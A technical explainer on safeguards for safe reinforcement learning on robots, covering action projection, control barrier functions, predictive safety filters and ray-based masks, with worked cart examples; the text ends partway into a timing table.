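# Projection-based and learned safeguards for action selection in safe reinforcement learning

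## Choosing safe actions while a robot is still learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error. It acts, observes the result, and shifts toward the actions that earned more reward. Safe reinforcement learning also requires that certain events, such as collisions, do not happen, and in stricter versions this applies during training too. On a robot, engineers often meet this requirement with a safeguard, a mechanism between the learning program and the motors. The program proposes a nominal action, the safeguard passes it on or alters it, and the robot receives the result, called the executed action.

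### The learning loop

At each time step the robot is in some state, a list of numbers such as joint angles and velocities. It takes an action, such as a set of motor commands, moves to a new state, and receives a reward, a number that measures progress on the task. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions, and is now usually a neural network. This setup is a Markov decision process, which means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

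The quantity to maximize is the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

g = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* that most modern algorithms train a critic and an actor at the same time. The critic estimates the return if the robot takes a given action in a given state and then follows its policy. The actor is the policy itself. The algorithm moves the critic's estimate toward the reward the robot received plus γ times the critic's estimate for the next step, and it adjusts the actor toward actions with higher estimated returns. This method, called actor-critic training, needs a lot of experience but no model of the robot's physics.

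That experience has to include actions the current policy would not pick, because otherwise the critic has no data on whether they are better. Deliberately trying such actions is called exploration, and in practice it is mostly random. In *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.2 kg four-legged robot to walk in about an hour, using its own physical experience. One of their two algorithms chose a random action roughly a quarter of the time. The other began with 2,000 steps, or about four minutes, of purely random motion.

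### What exploration does to hardware

The same project also documents damage to the robot. During development, the robot wore holes in its feet, fractured a hip cover and cracked its leg housings. A leg also broke off in one learning run, though a missing screw may have contributed. Knee motors on a cheaper version repeatedly triggered overheating warnings, and one shut down after about half an hour in a stress test with stalled joints. Lupu and colleagues had already shortened the initial phase of random actions from the default 5,000 steps, partly because these actions could harm the robot. Their main remedy was mechanical, combining oversized motors with joint limits that prevent the legs from hitting each other. This is sensible for a small research robot, but it does not protect a person standing next to a large one.

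*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, adds slow interaction and burdensome resets to the list and concludes that large-scale random exploration in the physical world is generally impractical. Simulators can handle much of the learning, but not all of it. When Lupu and colleagues moved policies from their simulator to the real robot, all the policies walked, but the best one in simulation ranked only sixth on hardware. So there is still a reason to learn on the real robot, where the risk continues after the random phase. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that while the robot's dynamics remain uncertain, every interaction is in effect exploratory and may end in catastrophic failure.

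### Why a limit on average cost does not protect a single step

The standard way to put safety into reinforcement learning is to use a constrained Markov decision process, in which the designer defines a cost separate from the reward, such as 1 for each collision. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected total cost per episode is at most a limit d.

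A limit on expected cost constrains only the average across episodes, so with d = 0.05, a robot that collides once in every twenty episodes meets it exactly. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, object that such formulations can still permit rare but catastrophic failures on individual runs. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that their own method, which uses this formulation, bounds the expected accumulated cost and that a particular run may exceed the bound. Setting the limit to zero would close this gap in theory, since costs that are never negative can average zero only if violations have probability zero. *SB-TRPO* (2025) argues for a zero limit wherever any violation is unacceptable, and reports that existing methods, built for softer limits, tend either to keep violating the constraint or to become safe by doing very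 little of the task.

Even a zero limit does not guarantee safety during training, because the constraint applies only to the final policy, and the robot must also execute every policy before it. According to *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), these approaches cannot impose safety at every time step because their guarantee holds only in probability and only at convergence. Some algorithms do provide guarantees before convergence. The algorithm of Vignola and colleagues, for example, keeps the expected cost under the limit in every training episode with high probability, but it needs prior knowledge of the dynamics and at least one policy already known to be safe.

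Cost limits are still useful. They usually require no model of the robot, and Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, see high potential for them where unsafe actions cause no major damage. A robot that trains near people or fragile equipment needs a different kind of requirement. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, require the state to stay in the permitted region and the action to stay within the motors' limits at every step of every run, from every starting state of interest.

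### Safe now, and able to stay safe

Enforcing a condition on each step requires considering future steps too, as the example of a cart on a straight track illustrates.

The cart has position p and velocity v. Every 0.1 seconds, a controller chooses an acceleration a between −1 and 1 and holds it until the next choice. The position p must stay at or below 1. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same system as a test case, but it limits the position on both sides and gives the highest reward at 2 and −2, outside the permitted range. A policy trained on that reward alone will drive the cart past the limit.

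At full braking a cart with forward velocity v travels a further v²/2 before it stops. So for v above 0 the state is recoverable exactly when

p + v²/2 ≤ 1,

assuming that braking can end between control steps, so that the cart can come to rest and stay there. A cart that is standing still or rolling backward is recoverable whenever p is at most 1.

When p = 0.5 and v = 0.9, the sum is 0.905, so the cart can still stop in time. After one step with acceleration a, the sum becomes 0.995 + 0.095a + 0.005a².

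| Action a | Next position | Next velocity | Where full braking would stop the cart |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.585 | 0.8 | 0.905 |
| 0 | 0.590 | 0.9 | 0.995 |
| 1 | 0.595 | 1.0 | 1.095 |

After a = 1, the cart is at p = 0.595 and can no longer avoid crossing the limit at p = 1. Even under full braking, it crosses about 0.56 seconds later, still moving at 0.44. A check on position alone would not detect this, because the cart is still well short of the limit. Coasting with a = 0 instead is safe by a margin of 0.005.

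Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) make the same distinction in their review of the field, *The Safety Filter*, with the example of a drone that has not yet hit anything but is flying toward an obstacle too fast to avoid it. The drone satisfies its constraint but is still unsafe. To separate the two cases, they use control-invariant sets. A set of states Ω is control-invariant if some controller can keep the robot in Ω whenever it starts there. If Ω also contains no failure states, a robot that starts inside it can avoid failure forever.

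The cart's recoverable states form such a set. While the cart moves forward, p + v²/2 changes at the rate v(1 + a). Full braking makes that rate zero, so the sum stays constant until the cart stops. No permitted acceleration makes the rate negative, so a cart with a sum above 1 cannot recover, and the recoverable states are the largest control-invariant set within the limit. Because the rate is never negative, the cart also avoids a problem that Hsu and colleagues raise about what happens between steps in discrete-time models. If the cart is still moving forward at the end of a step, the sum was never higher earlier in that step.

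The size of the control-invariant set affects how much the safeguard restricts the cart. The set of all states in which the cart is at rest with p at most 1 is also control-invariant, but a safeguard built on it would protect the cart by never letting it move. Hsu and colleagues note that some customers may return such robots.

Oh and colleagues define the safe action set in a given state as the actions after which every possible next state lies in the largest safe control-invariant set. For the cart at p = 0.5 and v = 0.9, the set runs from a = −1 to about a = 0.05. In an unrecoverable state the set is empty, and such states are not rare. Zhang and colleagues drew starting positions and velocities at random between −1 and 1 for 4,096 test episodes, and 350 of the starts were already unrecoverable, although each of them satisfied the position limit.

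The safe action set depends on the state, the physics and the limits, not on the policy, so it is the same for an untrained network as for a trained one. Oh and colleagues prove that the robot therefore stays recoverable throughout training, whichever learning algorithm proposes the actions, as long as every episode starts in a recoverable state and the safeguard always executes an action from this set.

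Almost nobody can compute the set exactly for a real robot. Hsu and colleagues say the general numerical method is practical only up to about six continuous state variables, because the computation it requires grows exponentially with their number. Working systems instead use a smaller set that they can verify. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish safe actions from provably safe ones. A sound check may reject a harmless action, but it must never accept a dangerous one. Each needless rejection limits how the robot can do its task.

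### Four safeguards and their names

Suppose the policy proposes a = 1 in the state above. The main families of safeguard differ in what they do next.

- Projection looks for the safe action closest to the proposal, usually by solving an optimization problem. The cart accelerates very gently.
- A shield checks the proposal against a model and blocks or replaces it if the check fails. The replacement may come from a backup policy, a controller whose only task is to keep the robot safe, and here that could mean full braking.
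- A safety critic is a learned function that predicts how dangerous an action is in a given state. It can flag a = 1, but something else has to supply the alternative.
- A learned corrector is a network that takes the state and the proposal and outputs a corrected action directly, with no search while the robot is running.

Designers combine these freely. Zhang and colleagues, for example, train a learned corrector with the help of a safety critic.

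Papers use the terms "shield" and "safety filter" inconsistently, so it is safer to classify a safeguard by what it does to an unsafe proposed action than by its name. Oh and colleagues reserve "shield" for safeguards that engineers derive from a simplified model with finitely many states, and "safety filter" for those that work on the original, often continuous, system. Few others follow this distinction. Hsu and colleagues list "model predictive shielding" among the safety filters. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) applies "shielding" to a projection method, which solves an optimization problem at each step. *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (2023) uses the two terms interchangeably, and *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) uses "shielding" for both control-theoretic and learned filters.

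### What "safe" can mean in a result

The word "safe" also has more than one meaning. A hard guarantee is a proof that no violation occurs, provided that stated assumptions about the robot and its surroundings hold. For the cart, the guarantee is that p is at most 1 at every control step if the cart starts in a recoverable state and executes only actions from the safe action set. The proof assumes brakes of strength 1. If wear has reduced them to 0.9, then after the supposedly safe action a = 0 the cart is at 0.59 with velocity 0.9, needs a distance of 0.45 to stop, and ends up at 1.04, past the limit of 1. Designers can allow for this by proving safety against every disturbance within some bound. This makes the safe action set smaller, and the guarantee still depends on disturbances staying within the bound.

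A probabilistic guarantee is also a proof, but it allows for failure even when all its assumptions are true. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version in which the robot stays in the safe set for the whole run with probability at least 1 − δ, for some small δ. In other methods the probability refers to something else. Some bound the risk of each step separately, and if the steps were independent, a 99.9 percent chance of safety per step would leave only about a 37 percent chance of getting through a thousand steps safely. In the work of Vignola and colleagues, the probability concerns the learning process. The limit on expected cost holds with high probability, but a single run can still go wrong.

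A safety rate is the measured share of test runs without a violation. Zhang and colleagues tested a simulated humanoid that had to walk while keeping clear of protected areas. With their safeguard, its safety rate was 99.95 percent over 4,096 runs, or two runs with a violation, compared with 80.37 percent for the same kind of walking policy without a safeguard. This is strong evidence that the safeguard works under the tested conditions, but it is not a proof, and Zhang and colleagues state that their learned controller has no formal guarantee. Even a perfect score over 4,096 independent runs would be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true failure rate of about 7 in 10,000. That estimate applies to other floors, pushes and obstacles only as far as they resemble the ones in the test.

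## How projection finds the nearest safe action

A projection safeguard alters the nominal action only as much as safety requires. Write n for the nominal action and A(s) for the safe action set in state s. The safeguard solves

minimize ½‖a − n‖² over all actions a in A(s)

and sends the solution to the motors. The double bars mean straight-line distance, and the factor ½ only simplifies the algebra. If n is already in the set, it passes through unchanged.

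Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, describe the set by inequalities on the state and action, which usually differ from the robot's safety limits because they must also keep it recoverable. For the cart at p = 0.5 and v = 0.9, the inequality is the stopping condition from before:

0.995 + 0.095a + 0.005a² ≤ 1.

Within the motor's range, this holds up to a ≈ 0.0525, the positive root of a² + 19a − 1 = 0. Projection therefore reduces a nominal action of 1 to this value, the strongest acceleration that still lets the cart stop at the limit.

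### One linear constraint

With a single motor, projection just cuts the action off at the end of an interval. With several motors it also has to settle how much each one changes. Suppose the only condition is g·a ≤ b, where the vector g records how strongly each motor affects the constrained quantity. The allowed actions then fill one side of a flat boundary, and g is perpendicular to that boundary. The shortest way back from an unsafe n runs along −g, so the solution has the form a = n − λg. Requiring g·a = b gives

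λ = (g·n − b) / (g·g),

and the safeguard uses λ = 0 whenever n already satisfies the condition.

No allowed action is closer to n than the one the formula gives. Any a with g·a ≤ b is at a distance ‖n − a‖ of at least g·(n − a)/‖g‖, which is at least (g·n − b)/‖g‖, and the formula's action is exactly that far from n. For example, if g = (1, 2), b = 1 and n = (1, 1), the nominal action exceeds the bound by 2, so λ = 2/5 and the executed action is (0.6, 0.2). The second motor's correction is twice as large as the first's because the second motor affects the constraint twice as much.

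### Several constraints at once

Real robots rarely have just one constraint. A seven-joint arm has fourteen from its motors' torque limits alone. Applying the formula to one constraint after another can miss the nearest safe action. For example, suppose the constraints are a₂ ≤ 0 and a₁ + a₂ ≤ 0, and the nominal action is (1, 2). Correcting for the first constraint and then the second gives (0.5, −0.5), at a distance of 2.55 from the nominal action. The reverse order gives (−0.5, 0), at a distance of 2.5. Both results are safe, but the nearest safe action is the corner (0, 0), where both constraints hold with equality, at a distance of 2.24.

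Finding the nearest safe action is difficult because nobody knows in advance which constraints will bind, meaning hold with equality at the solution. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, note that a program can try every combination if only a few constraints can bind at once. With 20 constraints, there are 1,140 combinations if three bind and over a million if any number can. A quadratic program (QP) solver avoids this enumeration. It handles any problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints, and because the squared distance is bowl-shaped, there is exactly one minimum to find. However, the solver must run an iterative computation at every control step.

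### Keeping the next state inside an invariant set

The solver still needs the constraints, and the most direct source is a control-invariant set of states. The safeguard predicts where an action can take the robot in one step and requires every possible result to lie in the set. Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, approximate the dynamics near the current state by a linear function of the action and add an error set W large enough to cover everything the linear function misses:

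next state = Ma + c + w, for some w in W.

If the invariant set has flat sides, side i is a condition of the form hᵢ·x ≤ kᵢ on the state x. The worst error for that side adds a fixed amount ρᵢ, so the condition on the action is

hᵢ·(Ma + c) + ρᵢ ≤ kᵢ.

This inequality is linear in a, and each side of the set has one. The set is robust control-invariant if every state in it has an action that satisfies all of these inequalities under the worst-case error.

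Listing every side can require a lot of computation in many dimensions. Walter and colleagues and Markgraf and colleagues therefore represent both sets as zonotopes, symmetric shapes such as boxes and hexagons that a computer stores as a center and a list of line segments. Checking exactly whether one zonotope contains another is co-NP-complete, so no efficient general method exists unless P = NP. Both teams instead use a stricter linear test, whose only possible error is to reject a zonotope that is actually contained in the other.

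In the cart example, this kind of caution makes the bound stricter than necessary. The exact condition is not linear because it contains the term 0.005a². Ignoring that term gives a ≤ 0.0526, which is unsafe because it slightly exceeds the true bound of 0.0525. Replacing the term with its largest possible value, 0.005, gives the safe bound a ≤ 0, but the cart then coasts when it could have accelerated a little.

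The designer can also compute the safe combinations of state and action before training starts. Schäfer, Rehrl and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Ideas from Model Predictive Control*, do this with model predictive control, which plans ahead by repeatedly solving an optimization problem. Their offline planner determines which pairs of state and action avoid what they call the "point of no return". During training and afterwards, the safeguard projects each nominal action onto this stored set. They trained a policy this way on a physical laboratory device and report that it explored successfully and converged. The device has only one degree of freedom, which makes this about the easiest hardware test possible. For a robot with many joints, storing such a set probably runs into the same exponential growth that Hsu and colleagues describe for computing invariant sets.

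### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function (CBF) h measures how far the state is from the edge of the safe set. It is positive inside, zero on the boundary and negative outside. The safeguard requires

rate of change of h ≥ −κh

for some constant κ > 0. (The general theory allows other increasing functions of h on the right.) Well inside the set h may fall quickly, but at the boundary it may not fall at all. Starting from h₀, it can therefore decay no faster than h₀e^(−κt), so it never becomes negative.

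Many robots have control-affine dynamics, which means that the state x changes at the rate f(x) + G(x)a. The action a enters linearly, but f and G can be complicated functions of the state. By the chain rule, h changes at the rate ∇h·f(x) + ∇h·G(x)a. At a given moment x is fixed, so the condition is linear in a and the projection is a quadratic program (QP).

For the cart moving forward, h = 1 − p − v²/2 works. It changes at the rate −v(1 + a), so the condition becomes

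a ≤ κh/v − 1.

In the state p = 0.5 and v = 0.9, h is 0.095. The cart's acceleration can be at most −0.89 with κ = 1, −0.47 with κ = 5, and 0.056 with κ = 10. A small κ therefore makes the cart slow down long before it has to. The limit for κ = 10 is slightly too high, because the condition assumes that the controller can revise the action continuously, but it holds each action for 0.1 seconds. If the cart accelerated at 0.056 for that long and then braked fully, it would stop at 1.0003, just past the limit of 1.

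A discrete-time version removes this error by bounding h at the next control step directly. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) states the condition so that h can fall by at most a chosen fraction of its value per step. If the fraction is 1, the condition is the one-step test for an invariant set, and the cart's action is again 0.0525. If it is one half, the cart must brake at −0.46. The drawback is that the next value of h may not be linear in the action. Schoellig and colleagues note that the problem is convex, and so has no misleading local solutions, if the next value of h is concave in the action. Otherwise it may be a small nonconvex problem.

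Finding a valid h is the hard part. Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, use simple barriers such as the distance to a joint's position limit. Acceleration changes position only by way of velocity, so they place a condition on the second derivative as well. In its fastest form without overshoot, the resulting bound is

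acceleration ≤ −λ × velocity + (λ²/4) × distance to the limit,

where λ is a tuning constant. Applied to the cart, λ = 2 demands an acceleration of −1.3 or lower, more braking than the cart has, although the cart could still stop in time. With λ = 8 the bound permits 0.8, after which it could not. The distance 1 − p contains no information about the brakes, while 1 − p − v²/2 does. A barrier is valid only if, in every state of the safe set, some action within the motor limits meets its condition. Muraccioli and colleagues include the torque limits in the same QP and accordingly treat the existence of a solution as a necessary condition for their guarantee.

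Their safeguard also measures nearness differently. One version minimizes the change in motor torque, and another minimizes the change in the acceleration that the torque produces. The two versions can select different safe actions because the same torque accelerates a light forearm more than a heavy leg.

### Planning a way to stop

A predictive safety filter needs only a small invariant set because it plans ahead. In *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) compute a sequence of future actions in which every predicted state and action respects the limits and the last state lies in a terminal set, where a known controller can keep the robot safe. Among such plans, the filter selects one whose first action is nearest to the nominal action. The rest of the plan proves that the robot can stay safe after taking that action. The robot executes only the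 first action, and the filter plans again at the next step.

The cart's terminal set can be the states of rest with p at most 1, which were too restrictive on their own. With planning, the answer depends on the number of steps in the plan, called the horizon. The results below are for a nominal action of 1 at p = 0.5 and v = 0.9.

| Horizon | Executed action | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| 8 steps | none exists | The cart cannot stop within 0.8 seconds |
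| 9 steps | −1 | Full braking throughout |
| 10 steps | 0 | One step of coasting, then nine of full braking |
| 11 steps | 0.05 | A gentle push, nine steps of full braking and a light final one |

The eleven-step plan stops the cart exactly at the limit. A longer horizon certifies more states and actions but enlarges the optimization problem. Schoellig and colleagues note that this problem is a QP when the dynamics are linear and the constraints and terminal set are flat-sided, and nonconvex when the dynamics are nonlinear. They describe the trade-off as shifting effort from computing a set offline to optimizing online.

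### The 2018 safety layer and its learned constraint

All of these constraints need a model of the robot. Dalal and colleagues learned theirs from data in 2018, in what they called a safety layer. They assumed that a measured quantity c, such as the distance to a wall, changes over one step in proportion to the action:

c(next state) ≈ c(state) + g(state)·a.

A small neural network outputs g. In the experiments by Dalal and colleagues, it had a single layer of ten hidden units. Because the approximation is linear in a, keeping c below its limit is a single linear constraint of the form above, and the same formula solves it. For several constraints, they assumed that at most one binds at a time and applied the largest of the individual corrections. Pham and colleagues had earlier run a full QP solver inside the policy, with constraints that experts wrote by hand.

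The layer was tested in four simulated tasks, two in which a ball follows a target and two in which a spaceship flies between walls. With the layer, there were no violations in ten training runs per task. The same algorithm without it had many, even when the reward penalized closeness to the walls. The layer also sped up learning, and in the spaceship tasks only the policy trained with it learned to reach the target. A violation ended the episode in those tasks, so without the layer the policy seldom got far enough to earn a reward.

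The result is weaker evidence about a physical robot than it appears. The published counts come from evaluation episodes, which alternated with training episodes. Before training, Dalal and colleagues also collected 1,000 episodes of random actions per task to fit g, each ending when time ran out or the system crossed a limit. Crossing a limit does no damage in a simulator, but on hardware this first phase would need its own safeguard.

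The projection is exact only with respect to the learned constraint. If the network gets the size of g wrong, the correction may be too small, and if it gets the sign wrong, the correction pushes the action toward the danger. More accurate predictions also don't guarantee a better safety layer. Dalal and colleagues found that data from episodes with one fixed random action gave more accurate predictions but a worse safety layer than data with a new random action at each step.

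Even a perfect one-step model would not guarantee safety, because it predicts only the next state. To allow for inertia, Dalal and colleagues started corrections early, 0.05 from the wall in a corridor of width 1. This suits systems in which actions have mostly short-term consequences, which they say are the systems they had in mind. It would fail for the cart. Even with the position limit moved to 0.95, a = 1 still passes a one-step check in the usual state, and if the cart later reaches p = 0.9 at v = 1, passing the check requires an acceleration of −10.

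*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) addresses some of these problems. It keeps the closed-form projection but derives the constraint from a learned barrier function. In one variant, a separate model predicts the next state, and errors in that model can make the direction of the correction inconsistent. A second variant learns directly how each action affects safety, without this model. In both variants, the constraint is still a learned estimate.

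### Why the policy does not matter to the proof

When a true invariant set replaces the learned constraint, we can give a short proof that the robot never leaves the set. Let Ω be a robust control-invariant set that contains no failure states.

1. The robot starts in Ω.
2. Suppose it is in Ω at some control step. Because Ω is robust control-invariant, the safe action set is not empty, and the projection returns one of its members.
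3. By the definition of the safe action set, that action keeps every next state the model allows inside Ω. The real next state is one of these, so the robot is in Ω at the next step too.

By induction, the state is in Ω at every step. The policy only chooses the nominal action n, and the proof holds for any n, so the guarantee of Oh and colleagues holds from the first training step.

A predictive filter uses its previous plan instead of the fixed set. After the robot executes the first action of a plan, the remaining actions still lead to the terminal set, so Wabersich and Zeilinger use them as a fallback. If no full-length plan exists at the next step, the filter searches for one that is a step shorter. With a perfect model, such a plan always exists because the rest of the old plan is one. If necessary, the filter keeps shortening the horizon until the robot reaches the terminal set, where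 the known controller takes over.

The argument for an invariant set rests on the following premises.

- The first state lies in Ω.
- Every state in Ω has an action, within the motor limits, that keeps all possible next states in Ω. Walter and colleagues state a version of this as an explicit assumption, that provable safety is possible in principle.
- The solver finds such an action before the motors need it.
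- The real next state is always among those the model predicts. This also requires a correct measurement of the current state.

The proof covers only the control steps themselves, so limits that must hold between them need a further check, which the cart passes.

### When the safe action set is empty

There may be no safe action to project onto if the robot starts outside Ω or a strong push moves it there. The same can happen in a recoverable state if the constraints are too cautious, as with λ = 2 for the cart. Zhang and colleagues object that in these cases projection does not define a least harmful action. If the solver only reports failure, the robot has no command when it may already be in danger.

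A common remedy is a soft constraint, which lets the action exceed the bound by some amount ε ≥ 0 and adds a penalty for ε to the objective. Schoellig and colleagues explain that in convex problems, a large enough penalty proportional to ε gives the hard-constrained solution whenever one exists. In the cart's usual state, a penalty of 10ε gives 0.0525, as before. A penalty of 5ε gives 0.5, and the cart can no longer stop in time.

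The weight matters even more once no action can keep the cart safe. At p = 0.595 and v = 1, the penalty of 10ε that was large enough before makes the cart brake at only −0.05, because the objective still rewards closeness to the nominal action of 1. Full braking, the least harmful choice, requires a weight above about 21. A penalty that is exact in recoverable states can therefore be too small to produce full braking in an emergency.

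*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces* extends Dalal and colleagues' safety layer to several agents. It uses soft constraints because the hard correction can lack a solution in that setting. In *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) add a second planning problem that always has a solution and steers the system back toward states where the original filter works. They prove that the system approaches those states over time, but a collision can still happen on the way.

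### When the model is wrong

Muraccioli and colleagues measured this failure unusually clearly by running the same kind of safeguard in simulation and on hardware. They applied it to policies after training, so their results concern the constraints and not exploration. There were no violations in simulation, where the model was nearly exact, or on a real seven-joint arm. On a real Unitree H1 humanoid, a policy that already included safety in its training violated limits 10.04 times per second. The safeguard reduced this by 92 percent, to 0.80 per second, although the ideal version of the method permits no violations.

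They attribute the remainder partly to the delay in estimating outside forces when a foot hits the ground. They also show that, for velocity limits, if the model error never adds more than δ to a joint's acceleration, a joint that starts within its limit exceeds it by at most δ/λ. With model error, the method therefore guarantees only that the system stays near the safe set, and it guarantees nothing if the QP has no solution.

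Another approach allows for the error in advance. Wabersich and Zeilinger's 2018 filter tightens the limits progressively along each plan because prediction errors accumulate. They prove that, for any amount of tightening, the filter keeps the system safe at all times with a chosen probability if the model error is small enough and a first plan exists. In their test, a simulated pendulum had to swing up to 180 degrees without passing 185. It succeeded after eight episodes, or 30 seconds, with no violations, and the filter intervened less as the model improved.

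By the end of a 20-step plan in that test, the limits were more than a third tighter than the real ones. Wabersich and Zeilinger chose this amount by random sampling in simulation, and the theorem does not supply a number. So the experiment supports the method, but they did not verify every premise of the theorem.

### When the set is not convex

A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Safe action sets are often not convex. For example, suppose a robot driving toward a pillar can pass it by steering at least 0.3 to the left or at least 0.3 to the right. Steering 0.3 either way is safe, but the average of those two actions steers the robot into the pillar. If the policy proposes going straight, both are equally near, and a tiny change in the proposal switches the nearest safe action from one side to the other.

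Safety does not strictly require convexity. The induction works with any action in the set, not just the nearest, so an action on either side would do. But a solver for nonconvex problems may stop at a local solution far from the nominal action. It may also fail to find a safe action that exists, and then the third premise fails. Markgraf and colleagues assume a convex set so that each nominal action has exactly one projection. They call the assumption mild because designers usually work with convex inner approximations anyway, which are convex sets that lie wholly inside the true set.

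For the robot at the pillar, such an approximation keeps one side and discards the other. The robot stays safe, but it may always have to pass on the left, even when its goal is on the right. If something later blocks the left side, the approximated set is empty even though a safe action still exists.

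## Why projection can be slow to compute, and what is faster

A projection safeguard has to find its action before the motors need it, and during training it may have to do so millions of times. Its computing time goes into four separate jobs:

- building the safe action set, partly before training and partly at each new state
- solving for the nearest safe action at each control step
- projecting whole batches of actions when the learning algorithm updates the policy
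- differentiating through the solver, so that the update accounts for how the projection changes the action

A robot running a finished policy needs only the first two. The other two arise in training, in algorithms that treat the projection as part of the policy. Such an algorithm stores past experience and draws a batch of states from it for each update, often 100 or 256. The current policy proposes a new action for each state, and the solver has to project each action.

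Suppose a controller runs at 50 Hz, so it has 20 ms per step, and each projection takes 1 ms. The robot trains for 10 million steps.

| When the solver runs | Number of projections | Total solving time |
|---|---|---|
| Once per control step | 10 million | 2.8 hours |
| Once per control step, plus 256 times per step for an update, one after another | 2.57 billion | About 30 days |

On a physical robot, the 2.8 hours do not lengthen training, because each solve fits within the 20 ms step. They add time only in a simulator that runs faster than the real robot. The 30 days are a problem in both cases. One update takes 256 ms, during which the robot takes almost 13 steps, so learning falls increasingly behind.

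### What makes one projection expensive

A typical QP solver repeatedly solves a system of linear equations until its answer is accurate enough. If every variable can affect every constraint, the work per repetition grows with the cube of the number of variables, so twice as many motors can mean eight times as much work. Extra constraints add less work, roughly in proportion to their number. For a one-step projection, these problems are usually small. A seven-joint arm has seven variables. *CuPIQP* (Song, Schwan and colleagues, 2026) uses a whole-body controller for a 29-joint humanoid as a benchmark, and even that has only 76 variables.

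Each step of planning ahead adds more variables. A quadrotor that plans 20 steps for its four rotors has 80 motor commands to choose. A dense solver, which ignores the order of the steps, does work that grows with the cube of the number of steps, N. But each planned state depends only on the state and action just before it, and a structured solver, which exploits this, needs time proportional to N. Song and colleagues reduce this to log N by working on many steps in parallel, as long as the graphics processor (GPU) has spare capacity. On batches of 1,024 quadrotor problems, their structured solver was about five times as fast as their dense one.

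Nonconvexity is worse, because a solver may not finish in reasonable time. Walter and colleagues keep all their sets convex because optimization problems are NP-hard in general, while a large class of convex problems, including these QPs, can be solved in polynomial time.

How the designer stores a set also affects the speed of projection. For zonotopes, the linear test that replaces the co-NP-complete containment check is faster, but it adds unknowns to the projection. A point in a zonotope uses each of its line segments by some fraction between −1 and 1. The test checks whether the outer zonotope's segments can form every segment of the inner zonotope, and the offset between the two centers, without any of them being used beyond its full length. The projection remains a QP, but if the inner set has 10 segments and the outer set 20, it gains 20 × 10 + 20 = 220 unknowns, even for a robot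 with one motor.

Finally, projection requires computing the set. Doing this before training keeps this computation out of the control loop, but Walter and colleagues warn that some tasks do not allow it. For example, a robot arm working among objects that people move needs a new set whenever the scene changes.

### Moving along a ray instead

The executed action does not have to be the nearest safe one. Kasaura, Miura and colleagues (2023) point out in *Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints* that the policy can learn to adjust its proposals to whatever map follows it. They test two maps that need no search, given an interior point c of the safe action set.

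The map called α-projection moves an unsafe nominal action n straight toward c and stops as soon as it is safe. Points on this line have the form c + t(n − c), where t = 0 is the interior point and t = 1 the nominal action. If the constraints are linear, gᵢ·a ≤ bᵢ, then constraint i holds as long as

t ≤ (bᵢ − gᵢ·c) / (gᵢ·(n − c)),

provided the denominator is positive. Otherwise moving toward n never violates that constraint. The safeguard computes this ratio for each constraint and uses the smallest, or 1 if all of them exceed 1.

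For the two constraints from before, a₂ ≤ 0 and a₁ + a₂ ≤ 0, with the nominal action (1, 2) and the interior point (−0.5, −0.5), the ratios are 0.5/2.5 = 0.2 and 1/4 = 0.25. The smaller ratio gives t = 0.2, so the executed action is (−0.2, 0). This takes two divisions instead of a solver, but the correction is slightly larger, with a distance from the nominal action of 2.33 compared with 2.24 for the true projection.

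Radial squashing, which Kasaura and colleagues introduce, uses the point b where the ray from c through n leaves the safe set:

executed action = c + tanh(‖n − c‖ / ‖b − c‖)(b − c).

The function tanh rises from 0 toward 1 without reaching it, so the result always lies inside the set. Unlike α-projection, this map also changes actions that were already safe, as do the ray masks that Walter and colleagues use. Their linear version, taken from Stolz and colleagues, shrinks the full range of motor commands along each ray until it fits the safe set. A hyperbolic version changes safe actions less. This approach is called continuous action masking because it leaves the policy only safe actions to choose from.

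For the cart at p = 0.5 and v = 0.9, the safe action set runs from −1 to 0.0525. If the interior point is the set's midpoint, −0.474, the maps give these results.

| Map | Nominal action 1 (unsafe) | Nominal action 0 (safe) |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | 0.0525 | 0 |
| α-projection | 0.0525 | 0 |
| Radial squashing | 0.049 | −0.097 |
| Linear ray mask | 0.0525 | −0.305 |
| Hyperbolic ray mask | 0.0525 | −0.094 |

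With the linear ray mask, a policy that proposes coasting gets moderate braking. It can still coast, but only by proposing a stronger acceleration.

The safety proof also holds for all of these maps, but they require the safe set to contain the whole line segment from c to each safe action. Every convex set meets this condition, as do some non-convex sets. The safe set for the robot at the pillar does not, because no interior point can be joined to the safe commands on both sides by line segments that stay within the set.

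### Why the ray mask was slower on a pendulum

Walter and colleagues timed 10,000 training steps on a simulated pendulum with three learning algorithms. Soft actor-critic (SAC) and proximal policy optimization (PPO) are standard methods that learn from sampled rewards. Short-horizon actor-critic (SHAC) also differentiates through the simulator. The table gives each algorithm's training time with a safeguard relative to its time without one.

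| Safeguard | SHAC | PPO | SAC |
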